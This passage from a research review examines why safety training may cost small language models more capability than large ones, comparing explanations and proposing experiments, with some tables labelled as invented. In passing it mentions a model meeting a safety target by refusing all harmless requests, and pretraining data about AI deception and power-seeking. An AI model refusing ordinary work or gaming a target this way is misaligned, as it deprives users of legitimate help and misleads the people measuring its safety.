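The smaller model had a higher alignment tax than the larger one after training on SafeChain, but a lower tax after training on STAR-1, which also made it much safer. A 1.5B network has the same capacity whichever dataset it trains on, so capacity alone cannot explain why the order reversed. The dataset that made the 1.5B model safest also reduced its skill the least, so greater safety did not come with greater skill loss.

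### Developers' own instruction tuning

Harmon and colleagues counted the correct answers that models lost and gained in post-training. The table gives both as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing, for Qwen2.5 models after their developer's instruction tuning. It covers the general models and a branch with extra pretraining on code.

| Size | General: lost | General: gained | Coder: lost | Coder: gained |
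|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The general models gained more than they lost at every size, so even the 3B model had a small bonus. Among the coder models, the 3B model lost 5.6 points more than it gained, while the 14B and 32B models came within a point of breaking even. Only the coder family therefore has a tax, and it mostly disappears with size.

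Extra pretraining may have used up the 3B coder model's spare capacity or made its weights more fragile. Some of the apparent loss may also be a failure to answer in the expected format. Harmon and colleagues gave worked examples to the untuned models but not to the tuned ones, and they noticed that code-trained models tested without examples sometimes buried their answers in program code.

The smaller general models also started with lower scores, so floor effects hide part of the size trend, as they did in Luo and colleagues' results. As a share of each model's initial score above chance, the losses were 17%, 14%, 11% and 9% from the smallest model to the largest, a steeper decline than in raw points.

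The direction of the trend also depended on the skill. Losses on logic questions fell from 10.9 points at 3B to 4.6 at 32B. Losses on knowledge questions rose from 6.8 points at 3B to 23.4 at 14B, then fell to 15.3 at 32B. The 14B model started with a higher knowledge score than the 3B model, but it also lost a larger share of that score, about 30% against 14%. If small models were losing facts for lack of storage, their knowledge scores should have fallen most. However, the knowledge questions also include counting objects and understanding short stories, so they don't test only facts.

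The s1.1 models, which were all trained to reason on the same small dataset, provide better evidence that size helps. The models lost 7.7 points at 7B, 5.3 at 14B and 3.9 at 32B. However, this was not alignment training, and the study did not measure drift, so the larger models may have lost less because they changed less.

### Fixing the level of safety

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, proposes a way to account for unequal safety gains. It defines the alignment burden as the resources a training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, such as a maximum rate of false answers. One version measures the capability a model loses in reaching that target. Because a benchmark point may not be comparable across model sizes, the proposal converts the loss into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. It allows negative values, since alignment can improve a model.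 It also limits how often the model may refuse harmless requests, so that a model cannot reach the target by refusing everything.

The paper reports finding no earlier work that measured alignment burden directly, and it does not itself measure the capability version. Its pilot on Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, counts how many training examples each model needs to reach a target. A run succeeds only if MMLU accuracy stays within 2 points of where it started. The pilot therefore measures training effort, and a model that loses no accuracy can get the same result as one that loses 1.9 points.

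Each doubling in model size roughly halved the number of examples needed to reduce false answers to 10%. It also cut by about 30% the number needed to reduce risky statements, such as a stated wish for power, to 5%. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views, the pilot did not establish whether the burden grew more slowly than model size.

Much of the larger models' advantage on false answers came from their lower starting rates. Before training, the smallest model chose a false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already almost at the target. When the target was instead half of each model's own starting rate, doubling model size reduced the number of examples needed by about 26%, compared with 47% under the original target measured the same way. This fits the elicitation account, in which a large model has less to change. For risky statements,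 the starting rate hardly varied with size, but larger models still needed fewer examples, so they seem to have learned more from each one.

The pilot's one hint of a tax is that the 0.5B model lost capability as it trained and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky statements. The model may have lacked spare capacity. Another possible reason is that every model trained with the same learning rate and LoRA rank. The adapter was equal to almost 2% of the smallest model's parameters and 0.3% of the largest's, so the same training may have changed the small model more.

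### Scores that are not taxes

Some studies use the term "alignment tax" without comparing models before and after alignment training. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared the scores of 63 base models from 16 families on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Among eight Pythia models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989. In many families, TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose among small models, but the two rose together among large ones. Amin calls the fall an alignment tax, although these models had no alignment training. A larger base model may do worse on TruthfulQA because it has learned more of the misconceptions in its training text.

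The size at which the pattern reversed varied from 0.12B parameters in one family to 7B in another, which suggests that parameter count does not determine it. Amin also reports a "coupling" between reasoning and truthfulness of 0.025 in Qwen2.5 at 1.5B parameters and 0.830 in Qwen3 at 1.7B, and attributes the difference to better training data. This comparison appears to be based on how similar the models' internal activations are for two sets of prompts, not on benchmark scores. Amin acknowledges that the two generations also differ in more than their data. The comparison may indicate that training can change what looks like an effect of size, but it provides little evidence about skills lost in post-training.

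In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 finished models on safety, security and privacy. Within families, the overall score rose quickly up to about 4B parameters and then flattened. Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 at 0.8B and 73.4 at 4B, but only about 3 points more at 27B. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models below 4B may lack the capacity to generalize safety principles. They did not test this, and the overall score also covers factual accuracy and secure programming, which would improve with size anyway. Even if limited capacity does make small models worse at learning safety, that would not show what they lose by learning it.

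*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between model size and safety, and reports that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks in most of the open model families it tested.

### What else changes with size

Models in an open family rarely differ only in size. The developers of Pythia pretrained every size on 300 billion tokens, so the smaller models had more tokens per parameter. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalyses Pythia models in a separate study of attacks on classifiers, and these range from about 39,000 tokens per parameter at the smallest size to 115 at the largest. As with Bai and colleagues' models, any effect of saturation or fragile weights would look like an effect of size.

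Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can also create a false size trend if a developer uses it only for a family's small models. Its effects can be far larger than the differences between sizes. Deniz and colleagues found that one kind of distillation cut a model's resistance to deliberately misleading text from 56.9 to 2.6, while another did much less damage to the same base model. All five models in the STAR-1 comparison were distilled, and the two smallest started from specialist mathematics models while the others started from general ones.

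A training recipe that suits a large model may suit a small one poorly. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained models of every size on feedback gathered mostly from 52B models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary safety data lowered a 7B model's reasoning scores, while a version rewritten to resemble the model's own output preserved them, with similar or better safety. If safety data written by a large model differ more from what a small model would write, the alignment tax could be higher for the small model even if it has ample spare capacity.

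## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Comparing sizes within an open model family can't show why small models lose more, because the models differ in too many ways. Experiments that change one thing at a time could show more. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the size effect. "Unclear" means the explanation makes no firm prediction.

| Question | Storage or saturation | Crowding | Gradient conflict | Fragile weights | Drift | Elicitation |
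|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does longer pretraining raise the tax at a fixed size? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No, it lowers it |
| At equal pretraining loss, do larger models have a lower tax? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| At equal drift and safety gain, do small models still lose more? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Does strong replay leave a tax in small models? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
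| Do parameters added before post-training lower the tax? | Yes | Only if they add width | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does a wider network with the same number of parameters have a lower tax? | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Do lost skills return after a few examples or brief retraining? | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| At equal tokens per parameter, does the tax of learning an arbitrary preference fall with size? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

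### Pretraining length and model size

To answer the first two questions, researchers could pretrain models of four sizes on each of four amounts of text and give all sixteen the same preference training. Marek and colleagues ran part of such a grid with Spanish and mathematics. The full grid would let researchers compare models at equal size, equal pretraining loss or equal tokens per parameter.

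Saturation and fragile weights both predict a higher tax after longer pretraining, while elicitation predicts a lower one because the extra text contains more examples of the desired behaviour. If both effects are real, the tax should first fall and then rise as pretraining gets longer. Adding parameters to the most heavily trained models could distinguish saturation from fragile weights, since new parameters add capacity but do not make the old weights less fragile.

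### Equal drift and equal safety gain

A small model may lose more capability only because training changed it more or improved its safety more, as happened in the STAR-1 comparison. Researchers could save copies of each model throughout post-training, then compare small and large models using copies with the same safety gain and the same drift, meaning how much training has changed the model. They should measure drift on the alignment prompts, because drift on general text is too close to the damage they want to explain, and matching it would hide the effect.

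This comparison cannot easily separate drift from elicitation, because a large model that starts closer to the wanted behaviour also needs to drift less. Researchers could make the large model drift further than necessary, for example by training it to give one fixed refusal instead of many different ones. If its tax then matched the small model's, that would mean starting closer helps only by reducing drift.

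Comparing models at equal drift can also hide fragility, since a fragile model may reach the same drift with a smaller change to its weights. A second comparison should therefore match models by how far their weights moved.

Optimizer settings need similar care. In one test in *A Deafening Silence*, a 6.9B model trained on mathematical text lost 3.21 benchmark points with Adam's usual $\epsilon$ and 0.52 with a larger one. The change reduced forgetting by 84% in benchmark points but by 74% in loss. In a 1.4B model, it reduced forgetting by 49% on both measures. Researchers should tune the optimizer separately for each model size and report both measures.

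### Replay and the recovery of lost skills

Only the storage explanation predicts a tax that replay cannot remove. Testing this requires a strong penalty and enough training for a small model to reach the same safety level as a large one. If the small model reaches that level without losing other skills, it had enough capacity. Gradient projection, which Sun and colleagues used on safety data, can test the conflict explanation. If conflict explains the size effect, projection should remove more of the tax in small models than in large ones.

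Brief retraining can show what kind of loss occurred, whereas replay prevents the loss. Suppose, with invented scores, that safety training lowers a model's score on a skill from 60 to 50, and that brief retraining on half of the questions raises its score on the other half to 58, recovering 8 of the 10 lost points. Researchers could check that retraining did not simply teach the skill by retraining a model that never had it on the same examples. If a test includes worked examples in the prompt, the model from before safety training should get the same examples.

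Recovery would be evidence against the storage explanation. It would fit the elicitation explanation well, though that explanation doesn't strictly require it, because post-training could bring out a behaviour the model already has and still destroy something else.

### Width without extra parameters

Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against the network's width, since only a tax from incidental overlap should keep falling as width grows. But wider models usually have more parameters too, so the spare-capacity explanation also predicts a falling curve.

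A better test would compare networks of the same size but different shapes. A transformer with 32 layers of width 2,048 and one with 8 layers of width 4,096 both have about 1.6B parameters, not counting embeddings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that how much a network can store barely depends on its shape, so only crowding clearly predicts a lower tax in the wider network. But depth affects what a network can learn, so the two would need to reach similar scores before post-training.

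Young's theory also allows a test at a single width. Researchers could measure the squared overlap between the safety direction and each task's direction before post-training, then check whether the tasks with the most overlap lose the most performance.

### Adding parameters before post-training

Adding parameters to a pretrained model is the most direct test of capacity, because the model gains room while its knowledge stays the same. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, describe a way to do this without changing the model's output. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W_1$, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by $W_2$. They duplicate $W_1$ and give each copy half of $W_2$:

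$$\operatorname{ReLU}\!\big(X\,[W_1\;\;W_1]\big)\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12 W_2\\[2pt] \tfrac12 W_2\end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{ReLU}(XW_1)\,W_2$$

For example, a unit with an activation of 4 and an output weight of 3 contributes 12. Two copies with output weights of 1.5 contribute 6 each, so the total is still 12.

They enlarged a 1B Gemma model in this way, froze the original weights and trained the new ones on tasks such as translation and science questions. The enlarged model generally learned the new tasks about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model, and its score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the least familiar tasks reduced that score almost to zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, which is a different problem from losing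 knowledge for lack of room.

Freezing the old weights may also explain much of the benefit. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting drops sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters are frozen, even when no parameters are added. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that freezing protects old facts because the model learns fewer new ones. Any comparison should therefore use models that have learned the same amount.

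Extra capacity alone did not prevent forgetting in Adila and colleagues' experiments. When they froze the original weights and added layers initialized at zero, the model forgot badly, and it forgot more as they added more layers. The starting values of the new parameters evidently matter, as well as their number.

A fair test would train every weight in both the original and the enlarged network. If researchers enlarge the network by copying units, they could split each output weight at random between the copies, for example dividing 3 into 1 and 2. This preserves the network's output and lets the copies diverge during training. With an equal split, the copies would receive identical updates and remain identical unless something such as dropout treated them differently, so the network would have more parameters but no more usable capacity.

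For mathematics, Adila and colleagues used a variant in which they trained both copies of $W_1$ and froze both halves of $W_2$. The same symmetry affects this variant, so its better results probably do not come from extra capacity.

An enlarged network also has more weights that training can change, which may increase forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes an experiment that adds neurons to compact image networks, on the hypothesis that the new neurons will learn local details of the new data and cause forgetting.

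*LLaMA Pro* (2024) comes closer to the fair test in one respect. It adds new blocks to a pretrained model, trains the model on specialist text and then trains all the blocks on about 80 million tokens of instructions. But the new blocks already hold specialist knowledge when instruction tuning starts, so they are no longer spare.

### Added parameters and safety data

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, added parameters specifically for safety training. They started with a post-trained 7B model. In each layer, they froze the feed-forward weights, added a second set for safety, and trained a small router to control how much each set contributes for each token. The table shows average scores before and after training on examples of safe answers, with and without general instruction data.

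| Model | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 51.3 | 48.9 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 23.6 |
| Enlarged, safety data only | 96.9 | 19.8 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 20.9 |
| Enlarged, safety and general data | 94.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 |

With safety data alone, the chat score fell by 29.1 points, even though the model had a new set of feed-forward weights and kept the old set intact. Adding general data reduced that loss to 10.8 points with the same number of parameters, so most of the loss did not come from a lack of spare capacity.

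The new weights started from the pretrained model, which had no chat training, so mixing them in may by itself have lowered the chat score. None of the six baselines is an ordinary 7B model trained only on the safety data, so the results also do not show whether the added parameters helped.

In another experiment, Morrison and colleagues built a model with separate sets of weights for mathematics, code and tool use, and added the safety set last. The safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0. The chat average fell by 1.9 points, and the other five averages each changed by at most 1.6. Safety training can therefore have a very small tax when it has its own parameters and includes general data, but the experiment does not show how much each condition contributes.

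### An arbitrary preference beside a familiar one

The capacity and elicitation explanations are hard to separate with ordinary alignment data, because a larger model has both more spare capacity and more knowledge of the desired behaviour. An experiment can separate them by teaching models a preference that none could have learned in pretraining.

Suppose researchers collect messages on 200 topics and write a formal and an informal answer to each. In the familiar version of the experiment, they train models to match the tone of the message, as people usually do. In the arbitrary version, all the messages have a neutral tone, and the researchers toss a coin for each topic to decide which answer the model should prefer, so it might have to be formal about gardening and informal about taxes. They then test the models on new messages about the same topics.

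Models cannot learn the coin tosses from pretraining, so models of every size should start at about 50% accuracy on the arbitrary version. By Shenfeld and colleagues' formula, each must drift at least 0.69 nats to reach 100%. In the familiar version, a small model that starts at 50% needs the same amount, but a large one that already matches the tone 90% of the time needs only 0.11 nats. The drift and elicitation explanations therefore predict that the tax will fall with size only in the familiar version, while the capacity explanation predicts a fall in both.

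The next table shows invented alignment taxes in benchmark points. A model whose score falls from 45 to 37 has a tax of 8.

| Invented outcome | Preference | 0.3B | 3B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| A | Arbitrary | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | Familiar | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | Arbitrary | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | Familiar | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| C | Arbitrary | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In outcome A, the tax falls by 8 points in both versions, so knowing the behaviour beforehand makes no difference to the size effect. That supports capacity in the broad sense. In outcome B, the tax falls only for the familiar preference, which supports elicitation. In outcome C, the tax falls by 10 points for the familiar preference and 4 for the arbitrary one. About 4 of the 10 points would come from something that helps with any preference, and the other 6 from familiarity. Spare capacity could not explain the 2-point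 bonus in the largest model.

Several other differences could produce the same patterns:

- A model may already lean one way on some topics. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma ended up with different values even after identical training on identical preference data. Researchers should measure each model's leanings first and repeat the experiment with fresh coin tosses.
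- Answers that the pretrained model finds unlikely may cause more forgetting, as *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also links forgetting at each step to the mismatch between the model and its training data. The formal and informal answers should be about equally likely before training.
- Large models may learn the coin tosses in fewer steps. The tax could then fall with size in both versions because large models need fewer updates, even if spare capacity plays no part. Researchers should compare models at equal accuracy and also after equal numbers of steps.
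- Pretrained models would learn the general format of a conversation at the same time, which is familiar in both versions. All the models should go through the same instruction tuning before the experiment begins.

The measure of absorbed information in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* could provide a further check. The arbitrary version should require more bits, particularly in large models.

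Outcome A would not show that storage is the limit, because the 200 coin tosses contain only 200 bits and a 0.3B model can hold about 600 million at 2 bits per parameter. To test storage, researchers could use more coin tosses without using more text, for example by tossing a coin for every subtopic. If 200,000 tosses caused no more damage than 200 in models that learned both sets equally well, storage could hardly be the cause. Even 200,000 bits is so little that only a very small or nearly full model is likely to show an effect.

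The experiment also needs enough model sizes, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends at least five, covering a hundredfold range. If the scores typically scatter by 1 point around a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size, the paper's precision formula gives an uncertainty of about 4 points in the difference between the two versions' total declines with five sizes. The experiment could then detect the 8-point difference in outcome B, but a 3-point difference could be due to chance.

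### Changing how familiar a behaviour is

A second design would teach every model the same behaviour but vary whether the model had seen it in pretraining. At each size, one model would pretrain on ordinary text and another on text with examples of the behaviour replaced by other text. If the elicitation explanation is right, removing the examples should raise the tax most in large models, because small models learn little of the behaviour from pretraining anyway. No published study seems to have done this at several model sizes.

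Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, but at only one model size. They pretrained 1B OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of toxic content. They then gave every model the same post-training on general preference data. The table shows the toxicity of the models' writing on one test and their loss on ordinary web text, before and after preference training.

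| Toxic share of pretraining text | Toxicity, before → after | Loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 → 38.9 | 2.60 → 2.71 |
| 10% | 49.5 → 27.5 | 2.62 → 2.73 |

The tax was the same in both models, a 0.11 rise in loss, but toxicity fell by 2.5 points in the first and by 22 in the second, which had more knowledge of toxic language. This fits the elicitation explanation, but the second model was also more toxic to begin with, and Li and colleagues did not compare the tax at equal levels of safety.

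Crowding could also explain the result. Li and colleagues expected it because, in a tiny network with four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when it appeared more often in training. Repeating the experiment at several widths could help tell the explanations apart. If crowding is the reason, the extra toxic text should matter less in very wide networks, where toxicity would overlap little with other concepts even without it.

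Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI in the training data of 6.9B models. One model trained on ordinary text, another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and a third on text with added invented documents about AI systems behaving well. All the models then had the same post-training. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were 0.49 with ordinary text, 0.48 with filtered text and 0.45 with the added documents.

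These scores are a weak test of elicitation, which might seem to predict a lower tax, and so a higher score, for the model with the added documents. The scores were measured after post-training, so the difference may have arisen in pretraining. The added documents also mostly concerned deception and power-seeking, while the safety data in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests and toxicity. Filtering out discussion of AI still leaves plenty of examples of people being polite or refusing to help with a crime, so it does not make the wanted behaviour unfamiliar.

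Experiments also need to check how familiar the skills at risk are to each model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 7B model on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became on its earlier instruction data. Among examples with the same starting loss, it forgot about a quarter as much on those that were already familiar to the pretrained model. If a benchmark is more familiar to large models than to small ones, large models may retain the skill it tests better even when they have no more spare capacity.

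The compute required is one obstacle to changing the pretraining text. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. At the same efficiency, a 30B model with 20 tokens per parameter would take about 95,000. The arbitrary-preference experiment needs much less compute because it can start from existing models.

### What would confirm or refute each explanation

Good evidence for a cause would come from changing it in both directions. If spare capacity explains the size effect, adding capacity to a small model should lower its alignment tax, and using up a large model's spare capacity through very long pretraining should raise its tax. Both effects should hold when drift and safety gain are kept equal. The next table gives the result that would most clearly refute each explanation as the main cause.

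| Explanation | Refuting result |
|---|---|
| Storage or saturation | With strong replay, small models become as safe as large ones and lose no other skills |
| Crowding | At a fixed number of parameters, extra width does not lower the tax on skills unrelated to safety |
| Gradient conflict | The size effect is just as large after gradient projection has removed the conflict |
| Fragile weights | Small models still lose more than large ones that are equally sensitive to noise |
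| Drift | Small models still lose more at equal drift and equal safety gain |
| Elicitation | The tax falls as much with size for an arbitrary preference as for a familiar one |

Refuting an explanation requires a precise measurement. For example, a noisy experiment that finds no effect of width does not refute crowding unless it can rule out an effect large enough to matter.

Some results would fit more than one explanation. If the tax falls with size only for the familiar preference, the cause could be either drift or elicitation, and forcing the large models to drift further would be needed to separate them. If the tax falls with size for both preferences, the capacity explanations remain possible, but so does faster learning in large models. If adding parameters lowers the tax, storage and gradient conflict both remain possible, because new parameters provide room for information and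 also new directions in which training can move. Repeating that test with gradient projection would help separate the two. If the added parameters still lowered the tax after projection had removed the conflict, storage would be the more likely cause.
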